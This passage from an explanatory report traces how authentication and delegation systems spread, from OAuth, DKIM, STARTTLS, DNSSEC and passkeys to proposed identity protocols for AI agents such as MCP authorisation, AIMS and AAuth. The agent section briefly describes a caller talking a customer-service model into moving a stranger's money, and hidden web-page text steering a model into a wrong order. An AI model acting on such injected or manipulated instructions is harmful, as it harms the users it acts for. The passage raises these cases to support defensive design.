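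A small group of web developers created the first version of OAuth to solve this, and the IETF published its successor, on which OpenID Connect is built, as a standard. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, describes four parties: the user, the application that wants access, the service that holds the data, and an authorisation server that issues permissions. The last two often belong to the same company. The usual process works like this:

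1. The developer of the printing service registers it with the photo site's authorisation server, typically by filling in a web form and accepting some legal terms. The server gives it an identifier and a secret.
2. When Alice asks to print her photos, the printing service sends her browser to the authorisation server and states the access it wants. As with OpenID, she enters her password only there. Once she approves, her browser returns with a temporary code.
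3. The printing service sends the code and its own secret directly to the server, which returns an access token.
4. The printing service includes the token with each request for a photo.

The token is usually a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. The printing service doesn't sign anything to show that the token is its own, so a thief who copies the token can use it until it expires or the photo site cancels it.

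An OAuth token's scope, the access it allows, is a list of words such as "read-photos". The authorisation server defines these words, and other servers may not recognise them. Each word adds access, whereas each detail added to an SPKI permission restricts it, for example from a whole file server to one folder. A program can work out the overlap between two SPKI permissions without knowing what the words in them mean. An outsider can't do this with OAuth scopes unless the server explains how they relate.

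### What the web gave up and what it gained

SPKI let any outsider with the right keys check who had given what to whom. An OAuth token may be just a random-looking string that the server looks up in its own database. Some tokens contain signed data that others can check if they have the server's public key. But the server signs the data, so the signature proves that the server issued the token, not that Alice agreed to it.

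The printing service also can't pass on a narrower permission by itself. If it wants a framing company to fetch one album, it can share its token, but that gives the company everything the token allows. Otherwise it must ask the authorisation server for a more limited token, and the server may refuse or have no scope for a single album. In SPKI, the printing service could sign another certificate covering only that album, if Alice had allowed it to delegate.

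A single company could start using OAuth on its own. A photo site could build an authorisation server, publish instructions and open its users' accounts to other developers. Users needed no key pair or new software, and the first printing service to register could immediately reach all of the site's customers.

OAuth systems were no more uniform than SPKI systems had been. Hardt warned that the standard left so much open that it would probably produce many incompatible versions, and that developers would have to set up each application separately for each server. A printing service that supports ten photo sites may therefore have to register ten times. Developers gain customers by doing this work, whereas PGP's first users got no such reward.

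Cancelling access is also simpler. Alice can withdraw the printing service's permission without changing her password. If someone breaks into the printing service, the photo site can disable the service's registration, which stops thieves from using stolen refresh tokens (longer-lived passes that applications exchange for new access tokens). Hardt pointed out that this is much faster than revoking the tokens one by one. Access tokens the thieves already hold may work until they expire, so servers often make them short-lived.

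Ellison had considered this trade-off in his 2003 reply to the lecturer. He thought that a list on the server or a service on the network could do anything certificates could do, and just as well. Such lists made revocation easier because there were no certificates in circulation for people to copy. Certificates were worth having when a computer might be cut off from the network and still need to make a decision, though it might then act on old information. A photo site is online whenever anyone uses it, so it could easily ask its own authorisation server. Ellison warned that even with a central list, somebody still has to notice that a permission should end and change the list.

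### Token exchange

OAuth's basic design works poorly when one service has to call another. Suppose Alice uses a travel site that books her hotel and then asks a separate payment service to charge her company. The travel site could forward the token it received from her, but that token may allow far more than a payment. The payment service also couldn't tell whether Alice or the travel site had sent the request.

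A 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, lets the travel site trade the token for a more suitable one. The site sends the authorisation server Alice's token and a second token that identifies the site itself, and specifies the service and scope it needs. If its rules allow, the server issues a new token with Alice as the subject and the travel site in a field called "act", for actor. The payment service can then tell that the travel site is acting for Alice. The server can also make the token valid only for the payment service and only briefly, for one minute in one of the standard's examples.

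Jones and colleagues call this delegation and distinguish it from impersonation, in which the new token identifies only Alice and the payment service treats the request as coming from her. The server's operator chooses between the two. Alice's original token can also contain a "may_act" field, which identifies a party allowed to act for her.

If the payment service exchanges the token again to call a bank, it becomes the current actor, and the travel site moves one level down in a nested record. The bank may use that record to see how the request reached it, but the standard forbids it to consider earlier actors when deciding whether to allow access. In SPKI, every person in the chain can narrow the permission, and the final recipient checks each step. The "act" field identifies the actors but does not record the limits each one set. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raise this gap in *Delegation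 Chain for OAuth 2.0*, a draft prompted partly by the need to track longer chains.

Revocation is looser too. The standard treats each exchange as a single event, so cancelling Alice's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens that came from it. Each operator has to decide whether to pass the cancellation on.

With token exchange, operators must also decide which authorisation servers to trust, which is hardest when the travel site and the payment service belong to different companies. In spring 2026 the IESG (2026) was still inviting comments on a proposed standard for carrying identity and permissions from one organisation's OAuth systems to another's.

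## What did the cryptographic systems that spread do differently?

A photo site could start using OAuth on its own and gain customers at once. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) looked for advantages of this kind in a series of case studies. Writing for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's overall design, they concluded that two things matter most to a protocol's early success. It has to meet a real need, so that everyone who must change something benefits enough to justify the change. Early adopters also have to benefit even if the rest of the internet changes nothing. Open specifications and free code can determine which of several similar protocols succeeds, but good technical design and security make little difference at the start.

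SSH, the program for controlling remote computers, relies on trust on first use. Experts criticised this "leap of faith", but users liked it because nobody had to set up a key infrastructure first.

PGP did well on the minor criteria that Thaler and Aboba published in 2008, with free code and an open standard, but badly on the two main ones. DKIM, free website certificates, encrypted messaging and passkeys all became widespread later, so they can be used to test the criteria.

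### Signatures that mail servers make

To use DKIM, an administrator makes one key pair for all of example.com, puts the private key on the mail server and publishes the public key as a DNS record. The server hashes the text of each outgoing message and some of its headers, signs the hash, and adds a header containing the signature and the domain's name. Bob's provider looks up the public key, checks the signature and feeds the result into its spam filter, without Alice or Bob having to do anything.

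Cranmer credited DKIM's success to this narrow design. DKIM bypasses mail programs, and finding the key is easy because every mail server already uses DNS. Revocation is also much easier than in PGP because a signature only has to stay valid until the message arrives. An administrator who loses a key can publish a new one and delete the old record.

DKIM improves delivery for senders. It also avoided an obstacle that kept people from signing their own mail: recipients can't reject unsigned messages while most of their correspondents don't sign. DKIM signatures had some value even when few domains signed, because providers could accept unsigned mail and still use a valid signature as one signal among many, for example to track how much spam each domain had sent.

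Later the large providers began to insist. Gmail started requiring some form of authentication in 2022, and the number of unauthenticated messages reaching its users fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Since February 2024, anyone who sends Gmail users more than 5,000 messages a day has needed three things:

- DKIM signatures
- SPF, a list in DNS of the servers that may send a domain's mail
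- DMARC, a DNS record with a policy for mail whose From line doesn't match the domain that SPF or DKIM confirmed

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that mail without SPF or DKIM may go to the spam folder or bounce. Google counted a further 65% fall in unauthenticated mail, or 265 billion fewer messages in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. If Google measured both falls the same way, less than a tenth of the original volume was left. Microsoft introduced similar rules for Outlook.com in May 2025.

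In the third quarter of 2026, 90.28% of the messages that the internet company Cloudflare scanned for its customers passed DKIM, according to TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). But in another Cloudflare analysis, over 44% of 450 million emails had no valid DKIM signature, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found*. The two samples can't contain the same mix of mail, so the true share is uncertain. *A Large-scale and Longitudinal Measurement Study of DKIM Deployment* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) found DKIM on only 28.1% of the million most popular domains. A few big senders account for most of the world's mail, so DKIM could cover most messages even if most domains don't use it.

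A DKIM signature proves much less than a PGP signature. A spammer can validly sign mail from a newly bought domain, and an email provider can sign any message in a user's name.

### Encryption that gives way

Mail servers use the STARTTLS command to set up opportunistic encryption with each other. Each operator can enable it without consulting anybody, and mail still reaches servers that don't support it. The Next Web reported that in 2014, 65% of the messages Gmail sent to other providers and 50% of those it received from them were encrypted in transit.

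Operators kept mail flowing by not insisting on valid certificates, which made the encryption easy to defeat. If the receiving server presents a certificate that has expired or is for the wrong name, the sending server can accept it, fall back to plain text or refuse to send. Most senders accept it, according to *SMTP downgrade attacks and MTA-STS* (2024), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. The connection is still encrypted, which stops someone who only listens, but not someone who intercepts it and presents their own certificate.

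A recent experiment shows how readily mail servers fall back to plain text. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *They Will See Johnny's Message*, had eight mail providers send messages to a test server that accepted only the newest kind of encryption, designed to resist quantum computers. Six of the providers couldn't use it. Because the server still allowed unencrypted mail, four of those six sent their messages in plain text, so the stricter setting left those messages less protected.

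The progress can also reverse. In the third quarter of 2025, 93.09% of the messages passing through Cloudflare's mail-forwarding service arrived encrypted. A year later, 76.76% did. TechnologyChecker traced the fall mainly to a growing share of mail sent over IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Only 44.26% of that mail arrived encrypted in September 2026. TechnologyChecker doesn't know which senders are responsible, and one forwarding service may not represent email in general.

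### DNSSEC and DANE

Engineers had designed a remedy for STARTTLS's weakness called DANE, which relies on DNSSEC, a system of signatures that lets servers detect forged DNS answers. The DNS root signs a fingerprint of .com's key, .com signs a fingerprint of example.com's key, and example.com signs its own records. With DANE, example.com can publish a fingerprint of its mail server's certificate in a signed record. A sending server that finds this record must encrypt and check for the matching certificate, so an attacker can't quietly remove the encryption.

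DNSSEC, like DKIM, requires only server operators to act, but very few have done so. APNIC estimates that around 5% of domains use DNSSEC and notes that large providers, including Gmail, don't support it. An older count in *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives much the same share, with 203,395 of 3.9 million popular domains linked into the chain of signatures.

DNSSEC has nearly everything PEM's designers wanted. Its root has operated since 2010, every domain already has a unique name, and each authority can vouch only for names beneath its own. So PEM might well have stalled even if someone had set up its root.

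The incentives explain DNSSEC's slow spread better. The domain's owner has to keep the signatures current, and a mistake can make the whole domain unreachable for people whose DNS service checks them. Those people get the benefit, and only if their service does check. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, wrote some years ago that such checking had stuck at around 10–15% worldwide, according to EFF. If 5% of domains sign and 15% of lookups include a check, and the two are unrelated, DNSSEC protects

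$$0.05 \times 0.15 = 0.0075,$$

or fewer than one lookup in a hundred. Sites also had another way to authenticate themselves, through ordinary web certificates, and no large provider sent unsigned domains' mail to the spam folder.

MTA-STS was designed partly to avoid relying on DNSSEC, so it publishes a domain's policy on a web page. EFF argued that the concentration of email helps adoption, since persuading a few large providers covers much of the world's mail. Small providers had a harder time because few popular open-source mail servers supported MTA-STS when EFF wrote.

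### Free certificates for websites

Websites show visitors certificates from the same kind of authorities that issue S/MIME certificates. This system had well-known flaws. Authorities charged for a tedious process, and in the DigiNotar incidents people obtained certificates for sites they had no connection to, which made it possible to intercept Gmail users' connections (APNIC, *Ten years of Let's Encrypt*, 2026).

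Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, issued its first certificate in September 2015. It doesn't charge, and it leaves the work to software:

1. A program on Alice's web server makes a key pair and asks for a certificate for alice.example.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random code.
3. The program puts the code at a particular address on the site.
4. Let's Encrypt fetches the code over the internet. If it is there, whoever asked controls the site, and Let's Encrypt signs a certificate.
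5. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires.

Alice sets this up once, and often the company that hosts her site does it for her. Let's Encrypt first issued a million certificates in one day in September 2018, helped considerably by the site builders Squarespace and Shopify, according to ISRG, which runs it. By late 2025 Let's Encrypt served more than 700 million websites (Aas, 2025, *A Note from our Executive Director*).

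Free certificates removed most of the cost of encrypting a website, and browser warnings gave even site owners who had never worried about eavesdroppers a reason to do it, because the warnings could frighten customers. Chrome began labelling unencrypted sites "Not Secure" in 2018 and tried the encrypted version of an address first from 2021 (Decipher, *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing*, 2025). In October 2025, *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that Chrome 154, due a year later, would ask for permission before a user's first visit to any public site without encryption.

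According to DIGIT, between 30 and 45% of Chrome's traffic was encrypted in 2015. By 2020, 95 to 99% of page visits were encrypted, and growth then stopped, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*. Willison (2025) quotes lower figures for Firefox, which rose from 39% at the start of 2016 to about 80%. Free certificates and browser warnings arrived within a few years of each other, so it is hard to divide the credit between them, and Aas doesn't claim all of it for Let's Encrypt.

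These certificates prove only that somebody controls a domain. A criminal who registers a misspelt version of a bank's address can get one as easily as the bank. Any accepted authority can still issue a certificate for any site, although public logs of certificates now help site owners spot false ones.

In the email survey, Clark and colleagues suggested a service like Let's Encrypt for email certificates, which would spare Alice the purchase and the paperwork. She would still have to manage keys on several devices and keep her old keys to open years of old mail, and her correspondents would need certificates too. A website keeps its key on a machine that is always on, can throw away an old key as soon as it has a new one, and doesn't need its visitors to have certificates.

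### Messaging apps

Of all widely used systems, encrypted messaging has come closest to PGP's original aim, because it encrypts messages between people's own devices. Wong's *A history of end-to-end encryption and the death of PGP* traces it to Off-the-Record, a 2004 add-on for chat programs described in a paper subtitled "Why Not To Use PGP". Off-the-Record required both people to be online. The app that became Signal removed this requirement in 2013, and WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Skype later adopted its protocol.

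When Bob installs WhatsApp or Signal, the app makes several key pairs and uploads the public keys to the operator's server. Suppose one private key is the number $b$, and the public key is $g^b$, where $g$ is a number that everyone knows and the arithmetic is of a kind that nobody can practically reverse. When Alice first writes to Bob, her phone fetches $g^b$, picks its own secret number $a$, and sends $g^a$ along with the message. Both phones can now compute the same secret, since

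$$(g^b)^a = (g^a)^b.$$

The real protocol mixes several such secrets together. The phones use a one-way calculation to derive a new key for every message from the result, and delete each key after use. A thief who copies today's keys from Bob's phone can't work backwards to decrypt messages he intercepted last month. The phones also add fresh secrets as the conversation continues, so eventually the thief can't read new messages either. With PGP, a thief who steals one private key can decrypt ten years of mail.

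Users only have to install an app that their friends already use. The app already has a key for everyone it can reach, so the threshold that kept people from adopting PGP doesn't exist. WhatsApp had about a billion users when it finished turning on end-to-end encryption for everyone in 2016. Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) puts the number of people using apps such as WhatsApp and Signal in the billions.

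WhatsApp also gave up less by encrypting messages end to end than an email provider would. According to Clark and colleagues, messaging apps largely avoid having to filter spam by restricting who can contact a user. People also don't expect to search decades of chats on the company's servers.

Moxie Marlinspike, Signal's founder, argued in 2019 that improvements in security and privacy don't go together with slow-moving decentralised protocols. A company that runs the servers and writes the app can change the encryption for everybody within weeks, whereas OpenPGP's developers have to persuade one another and then wait for users to update. Developers of XMPP and Matrix, two open chat systems with many independent servers, published replies, though Matrix was still working towards encryption by default at the time. The evidence so far favours Marlinspike on speed, but users of a centralised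 app depend on one company and generally can't write to users of other apps.

### Checking the operator with key transparency

The operator of a messaging app, like a mail provider with a key directory, could supply a false key, and few users compare fingerprints to rule this out. Key transparency lets software do most of the checking.

The operator keeps a directory with an entry for each user's public keys and arranges the entries in a tree. It hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs,

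$$h = H(h_{\text{left}}, h_{\text{right}}),$$

and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. At regular intervals the operator publishes a new signed root.

When Alice's phone asks for Bob's key, it also receives the neighbouring hashes on the path from his entry to the root. The phone uses them to recompute the root and compares the result with the published one. A tree of $N$ entries needs about $\log_2 N$ of these hashes, which is only 31 for two billion users. Bob's phone checks his own entry for keys that he didn't create. An independent auditor checks that each new version of the tree doesn't delete or rewrite anything in the previous one.

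Suppose the operator wants to give Alice a false key for Bob. If it puts the key in the directory, Bob's phone can find it there. If it shows Alice a separate version of the directory, her root won't match the audited one. Clark and colleagues describe CONIKS, a research design in which an operator that has lied to Alice once has to keep lying to her consistently or be caught, so she has a long time to discover the lie.

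Cloudflare has been WhatsApp's auditor since September 2024. In February 2026 it opened a public page showing the latest checked roots for WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger.

The auditor can confirm that the operator hasn't rewritten the record, but not that a key belongs to Bob. The check may expose a false key only after a message has leaked. The operator also wrote the app on Bob's phone, so a dishonest operator could change the app instead of the directory. Still, the check gives users more protection than most PGP users had, since most of them never compared fingerprints. It arrived about eight years after WhatsApp's encryption. This order fits Thaler and Aboba's observation that security weaknesses rarely limit a protocol's early success if its developers can correct them later.

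### Passkeys and Sigstore

When Alice creates a passkey at a shop's website, her phone keeps the private key and sends the shop the public one. To log in, she unlocks the phone with a fingerprint or PIN, and it signs a random number from the shop. A fake site gets nothing useful, because the browser offers a passkey only to the domain it was created for.

When Alice signs in to an online shop with a passkey, the shop only needs to check that she is using the same key as before. It doesn't need to know who she is, so the problem of tying a key to a person almost disappears. The shop can adopt passkeys without consulting anyone else and keep passwords for customers who prefer them. Both benefit immediately, because Alice types less and the shop loses fewer accounts to fraud.

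Earlier versions of the technology behind passkeys mostly kept the private key on one device, often a small USB stick, and people who lost the device could be locked out. In 2022 Apple, Google and Microsoft agreed to support passkeys that work across a user's devices. Apple's and Google's password managers now copy the keys, in encrypted form, to a user's other devices. Google reported in late 2024 that 800 million of its accounts had used passkeys, but that figure doesn't show how often people choose a passkey over a password.

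The platform manages Alice's passkeys much as an IT department manages an employee's S/MIME keys. The drawbacks are that someone who takes over her Apple or Google account may gain access to her passkeys, and that moving to another company's devices can be awkward. Losing a passkey matters less than losing a PGP key, because the shop can let her register a new passkey after checking her email, while nobody can recover mail encrypted to a lost PGP key.

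Sigstore made a similar trade for signing software, a job that OpenPGP already does well at Debian. A developer logs in with an existing account, such as GitHub or Google, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that binds the account to a new public key. The developer's program signs the software and discards the private key, so developers don't have to guard a key for years. The design resembles Mozilla's Persona. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports 46 million signatures within 13 months of Sigstore's public release in 2021, and use by the main package collections for Python, Java and JavaScript. Anyone who relies on the signatures has to trust the account provider to identify the developer correctly.

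### Encrypted webmail

Proton and Tutanota brought encrypted email to millions of people without much cooperation from other providers. They fit Thaler and Aboba's criteria better than they first appear, because each sells a mailbox that can exchange mail with any address from the first day. Mail to people outside the service normally goes out unprotected, but the sender can set a password, and the recipient then gets a link to a web page.

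Proton announced in 2023 that it had passed 100 million accounts, a total that includes people who use only its other products. Even if every account were an active mailbox, that would be about 2% of the world's email users. Proton's growth is therefore weak evidence of how much email is end-to-end encrypted. A Proton customer whose friends all use Gmail gets encrypted storage and a provider that doesn't sell advertisements, but hardly any end-to-end encryption.

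Webmail also requires users to trust the operator again. Clark and colleagues explain that a browser may download the program each time the user visits, so a provider under a court order could send one customer a version that captures her password. Most of these services gave users no way to check one another's keys.

Google has moved in the same direction for organisations. In April 2026 it extended end-to-end encryption to Gmail's phone apps, but only for eligible customers of Workspace, its paid service, according to TechRepublic's *Google Rolls Out End-to-End Encryption to Eligible Gmail Users on Mobile* (2026).

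### The same upgrade on the web and in email

The web and email are now replacing the same methods that servers use to agree on encryption keys, because an eavesdropper could record traffic today and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break those methods. In 2024 NIST published a replacement, ML-KEM. Since the mathematics is the same everywhere, differences in how fast ML-KEM spreads must come mostly from how each system gets its updates.

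On the web, browser makers and the big network companies adopted the method quickly. Cloudflare found that the share of its visitors supporting it rose from under 3% at the start of 2024 to over 60% in February 2026. The servers behind the sites adopted it more slowly. About 10% supported it, though this was ten times the share a year earlier, after common software libraries turned it on by default.

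For connections between mail servers, Park and colleagues found support at 33.1% of the popular domains they followed, and Google ran the servers for about 87% of the supporting domains. When Google updated its servers, every company that rents its mail service got the update too. The Microsoft servers they measured had no support, so neither did the domains of Microsoft's customers.

Encrypted messages themselves have hardly begun to move to quantum-resistant encryption. Park and colleagues examined 27 combinations of mail program and operating system that support OpenPGP, S/MIME or both, and none of them could create a quantum-resistant key. Users have to make one with another tool and import it. Of the 19 OpenPGP test keys, only three completed an exchange both in programs built on GnuPG and in programs built on PGPony, another implementation. For S/MIME, four certificate stores accepted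 the new certificates, but only two could encrypt to them. People who need protection for decades have the best reason to use PGP, but they will probably get this upgrade last.

### Did they solve PGP's problem?

The criteria of Thaler and Aboba separate the systems fairly well, with DNSSEC on PGP's side of the line.

| System | Who had to act | What they gained early on | What users have to accept |
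|---|---|---|---|
| DKIM | mail server operators | better delivery and filtering | proof of the domain only |
| STARTTLS | mail server operators | protection from passive eavesdroppers | an attacker can turn it off |
| Website certificates | site owners and hosts | no browser warnings | proof of the domain only |
| WhatsApp, Signal | one operator | encryption for all users at once | the operator hands out the keys |
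| Passkeys | platforms and sites | fewer stolen accounts | the platform looks after the keys |
| DNSSEC with DANE | domain owners, DNS services and mail servers | little until others check | errors can cut off a domain |
| PGP encryption | both correspondents | nothing until the other joins | looking after their own keys |

Zimmermann wanted any two people to be able to write to each other privately, whatever provider they used, without trusting a company or a government. Most of the systems that spread solved an easier problem. DKIM and website certificates identify domains, STARTTLS leaves the text readable on every mail server that handles it, and a passkey only has to authenticate a user to the site where it was registered.

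The systems that spread also relied on whoever assigned or confirmed a name to say which key belonged to it, an easy method that PGP deliberately gave up. A domain's owner publishes its DKIM key in the domain's records, WhatsApp confirms a phone number and then lists the key for it, and a shop stores a passkey next to the account it opened. Email providers assign addresses, so they could have done the same for PGP keys, as Proton does for its customers. But PGP's users regarded the providers as one of the threats, so somebody else had to establish who owned each key.

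Some of the systems that spread solved hard problems. Messaging apps, for example, keep the operator from reading messages in normal use, which is most of what PGP promised, and they do it for people who would never have set up a key. That weakens the argument that PGP failed because nobody wanted privacy. People who didn't want encryption enough to spend an afternoon on it still accepted it when it took no effort.

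The apps gave up the openness of email. Anyone can start a mail server, and its users can write to any address. For email to offer WhatsApp's protection, thousands of independent operators would have to publish keys for their own users, check each other's keys, and agree on how to do both.

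## What identity and delegation protocols are proposed for AI agents?

If Alice wants an AI agent to book her flights, the simplest way is to give it her airline password or an access token copied from her browser. The airline's server can't distinguish the agent's requests from hers, so its records show that she made the booking. If the agent books the wrong week, the records don't show whether Alice or the agent chose the date, or how much she had allowed it to spend. The airline also can't block the agent without blocking Alice.

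*AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) describes a related problem with customer-service bots that log in through a "service account" with access to every customer's records. The bot works out who is calling and supplies that customer's number with each request. This was tolerable when programmers wrote every step the bot could take. But a language model can confuse two patients and send one's prescription to the other, or a caller can talk it into moving money out of a stranger's bank account. The server accepts both requests because the service account has permission to make them.

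A service that deals with agents may need answers to four separate questions:

- Which software sent the request?
- Which running copy of it? A company may run a million copies of an assistant at once, and perhaps only one has gone wrong.
- For whom is it acting?
- With what authority?

Web bots can already prove which company runs them without proving anything about the customer. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), a guide to the competing proposals by a consultant on identity standards, separates an agent's identity from its mission (what it is trying to do, and within what limits) and from the evidence and policies that a service uses to decide whether to allow an action.

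### One booking, step by step

Alice asks her assistant, which the company vendor.example runs, to book a flight to Lisbon for at most 400 dollars. The assistant finds a booking agent that belongs to a travel site. The booking agent reserves a seat and hands the payment to a second agent, which belongs to a payment company. Each kind of proposal covers a different part of this chain:

1. Alice records what she allows. Her phone can sign a "mandate" containing the price limit, or a service she trusts can store her instruction and her approval.
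2. vendor.example starts a copy of the assistant. The copy makes a key pair, and vendor.example signs a short-lived credential that binds the public key to the copy's name.
3. The assistant reads the booking agent's description, a file that lists what the agent can do and how to log in to it.
4. The assistant signs its request with its private key. The booking agent checks the signature and the credential.
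5. The booking agent needs to know that Alice agreed. She logs in to an authorisation server and approves the request, and the server issues an access token.
6. The booking agent calls the payment agent. It signs this request with its own key and includes some evidence that the order began with Alice.
7. The payment agent compares the price with her limit and charges her card.

| What gets signed | Who signs it | What it helps to establish |
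|---|---|---|
| Alice's mandate | Alice's phone | for whom, with what authority |
| The assistant's credential | vendor.example | which software, which copy |
| The booking agent's description | the travel site | whom the assistant is dealing with |
| The assistant's request | the running copy | that this copy sent it |
| The access token | the authorisation server | for whom, with what authority |
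| The payment request | the booking agent | which agent wants the money |

Step 6 is the hardest. The payment company may never have dealt with Alice's assistant, and the assistant signed a request to the booking agent, not a payment. The payment company therefore relies on whatever evidence the booking agent passes on, and the proposals differ most over what that evidence should be. Some extend OAuth, some adapt the identity systems that companies already use for their own servers, and others define new credentials.

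### Extensions of OAuth

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common format for connecting AI programs to tools and data. If a calendar company sets up an MCP server, any agent that supports the protocol can use the calendar. Authorisation is optional in MCP, but the protocol specifies OAuth 2.1, a consolidated version of OAuth 2.0, for servers on the web that require it.

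The assistant contacts the MCP server, which refuses the request and points it to an authorisation server. After the usual OAuth login, the assistant receives a token for that MCP server only. The server must reject tokens meant for other services and must not pass Alice's token on. If the travel site ran its booking agent as an MCP server, the agent would need a separate token for the payment company. MCP's OAuth rules don't apply to servers on Alice's own computer, which take their credentials, often fixed keys, from local settings.

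Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, doubts that OAuth suits agents. Under OAuth, developers normally register their programs in advance, but agents discover services as they work. MCP therefore began with automatic registration, in which each server gives the program a new identifier. In *AAuth Protocol* (2026), Hardt objects that the agent still has no identity it can use across services. He adds that a thief can use a stolen bearer token, that an MCP server doesn't prove its identity cryptographically, and that the protocol doesn't record the agent's task.

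Hardt is proposing a rival system, and some of his objections are weaker than they look. Since November 2025, MCP has let a program use one identifier everywhere, the address of a web page that describes it. An MCP server on the web also proves its domain with an ordinary website certificate, though it doesn't sign a statement of the access it requested. OAuth's optional DPoP extension ties a token to a key, and Hardt himself considers it the right choice for existing OAuth systems. His objection that there is no record of the task is harder to answer.

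Rosenberg and White's draft covers customers who reach an agent by phone or text message. OAuth's browser login doesn't work during a phone call. In their scheme, the agent asks for personal details, as a human operator would, and sends them to the authorisation server. If the details match a customer, the server issues a token that works only for that customer's account, so the agent no longer needs a service account.

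The security of this method depends on how few combinations of details belong to real people. Suppose John Smith gives the last four digits of his social security number and his date of birth, 3 April 1975, and the model wrongly passes on 4 March 1975. The server would issue a token for the wrong person only if another John Smith had the same four digits and that birthday. If the company had 1,000 customers called John Smith, the expected number of others with his four digits would be about 0.1. If birthdays are spread evenly over a century, the chance of a wrong match is roughly

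$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{36{,}500} \approx \frac{1}{365{,}000}.$$

This estimate covers only random errors. Rosenberg and White point out that a famous actor's birthday may be in a model's training data, and they suggest asking for more details or less public ones. The method also can't stop a thief who has someone's correct details, or a model that reuses a previous caller's details. For risky actions, such as large transfers, the draft adds approval by a human employee.

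The draft's section on how the agent exchanges personal details for a token is only a placeholder. The draft expired in April 2026.

*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a draft written at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, combines several OAuth extensions to cover more of the booking chain. It brings together identity across organisations, policy checks, delegation through several services and evidence of the user's consent. That evidence would fill a gap in ordinary OAuth, whose tokens don't prove that Alice agreed.

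The IETF's OAuth working group hasn't settled on an approach. It held online meetings in September 2026, and scheduled more for October, to examine whether OAuth's assumptions still hold when software acts with less direct human involvement. Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group may discuss a proposal without ever accepting it as a standard.

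### Treating an agent as a workload

Large companies already need their programs to identify themselves to one another. Many use SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, which engineers call workloads. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) group is developing more general standards of the same kind.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating an AI agent as one more workload. Its model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), mostly specifies how to combine existing standards. A participant in the project wrote in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that engineers faced an "assembly gap" rather than a shortage of standards, because new proposals kept reinventing token formats and credentials that large systems already used.

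Under AIMS, the travel site would give its booking agent one identifier, such as spiffe://travel.example/booking. When a copy of the agent starts, the site's identity system checks evidence about it, such as which machine it runs on and whether its software is the approved version. If the evidence satisfies the site's policy, the system issues a credential that binds the identifier to a public key. With SPIFFE, several copies of one program can share an identifier while each holds its own key.

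The credential is short-lived, and the software renews it automatically, repeating the checks each time. As in SPKI, short lifetimes reduce the need for revocation. A copy of the software that fails the checks can't get a new credential. Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys (passwords that a service gives to programs) an "antipattern" for agents. Such a key works for anyone who copies it, doesn't show who is using it, and usually lasts a long time because replacing it is awkward.

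The booking agent can prove its identity in two ways. It can present its credential while setting up the encrypted connection, which works well inside one company's network. On the open internet, though, proxies often end one connection and start another, so the final server receives the proxy's identity instead of the agent's. The agent can also sign each request, and the signature passes through the proxy unchanged. The recipient must then guard against attackers resending copied requests, usually by checking each request's expiry time and a number that the agent uses only once.

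The draft also forbids giving the language model access to any credentials. The surrounding program holds the keys and signs the requests, so text hidden in a web page can't make the model reveal a key. But hidden text may still cause the model to order the wrong flight, and the program would then sign the order. Signing makes the model's mistakes easier to trace to a particular agent, but doesn't necessarily make them less common.

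AIMS identifies the software that is running and the specific copy of it, and uses OAuth for the user's identity and the agent's authority. An agent's mission is usually an instruction in ordinary language, which must be converted into a list of access requests before the agent can ask for permission. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step, but their specification does not cover the method.

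Hardt objects that workload identity works inside one company's "trust domain" and doesn't help an agent that needs services elsewhere. Kasselman and colleagues propose that the agent exchange its credential for one that the other environment accepts, for example through OAuth token exchange. This works if the two organisations have agreed to accept each other's credentials, as supply-chain partners might, but Alice's assistant has no such agreement with a travel site it has just found.

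AIMS has more formal support than most of these proposals. Its six authors work at Defakto Security, Amazon's cloud division, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. By September 2026 the WIMSE group had adopted the draft as its own work, under a new name. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a draft by Huawei engineers on the same subject, aims to give agents independent identities and a way to manage their credentials.

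### Hardt's AAuth

Hardt's AAuth is a new protocol that would work alongside OAuth and is meant to address all four questions. It is unrelated to Rosenberg and White's draft of the same name.

In AAuth, every copy of an agent has its own identifier and key pair. Alice's assistant might be aauth:planner.7f3c@vendor.example, where the part after the @ is the domain of the company that vouches for it. Anyone can fetch that company's public key from its website and check the agent's credential, so the agent doesn't need to register with a service before using it. The agent signs every request, and the signature covers the service's address and the kind of request. A thief can't use a stolen token without the agent's private key.

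Alice also chooses a "person server", which represents her to other services, handles her approvals and keeps a record. A booking would go as follows:

1. The assistant requests a "person token" for the travel site from Alice's person server. If the assistant hasn't dealt with this site before, the person server should ask Alice first.
2. The assistant sends its request to the booking agent with the person token. The booking agent learns which customer the request is for, but not her name.
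3. The booking agent replies with a "resource token", a signed statement of the permission it requires.
4. The assistant forwards this to the person server, which asks Alice to approve and then issues an authorisation token.
5. The assistant sends its request again with the new token, and the booking agent reserves the seat.

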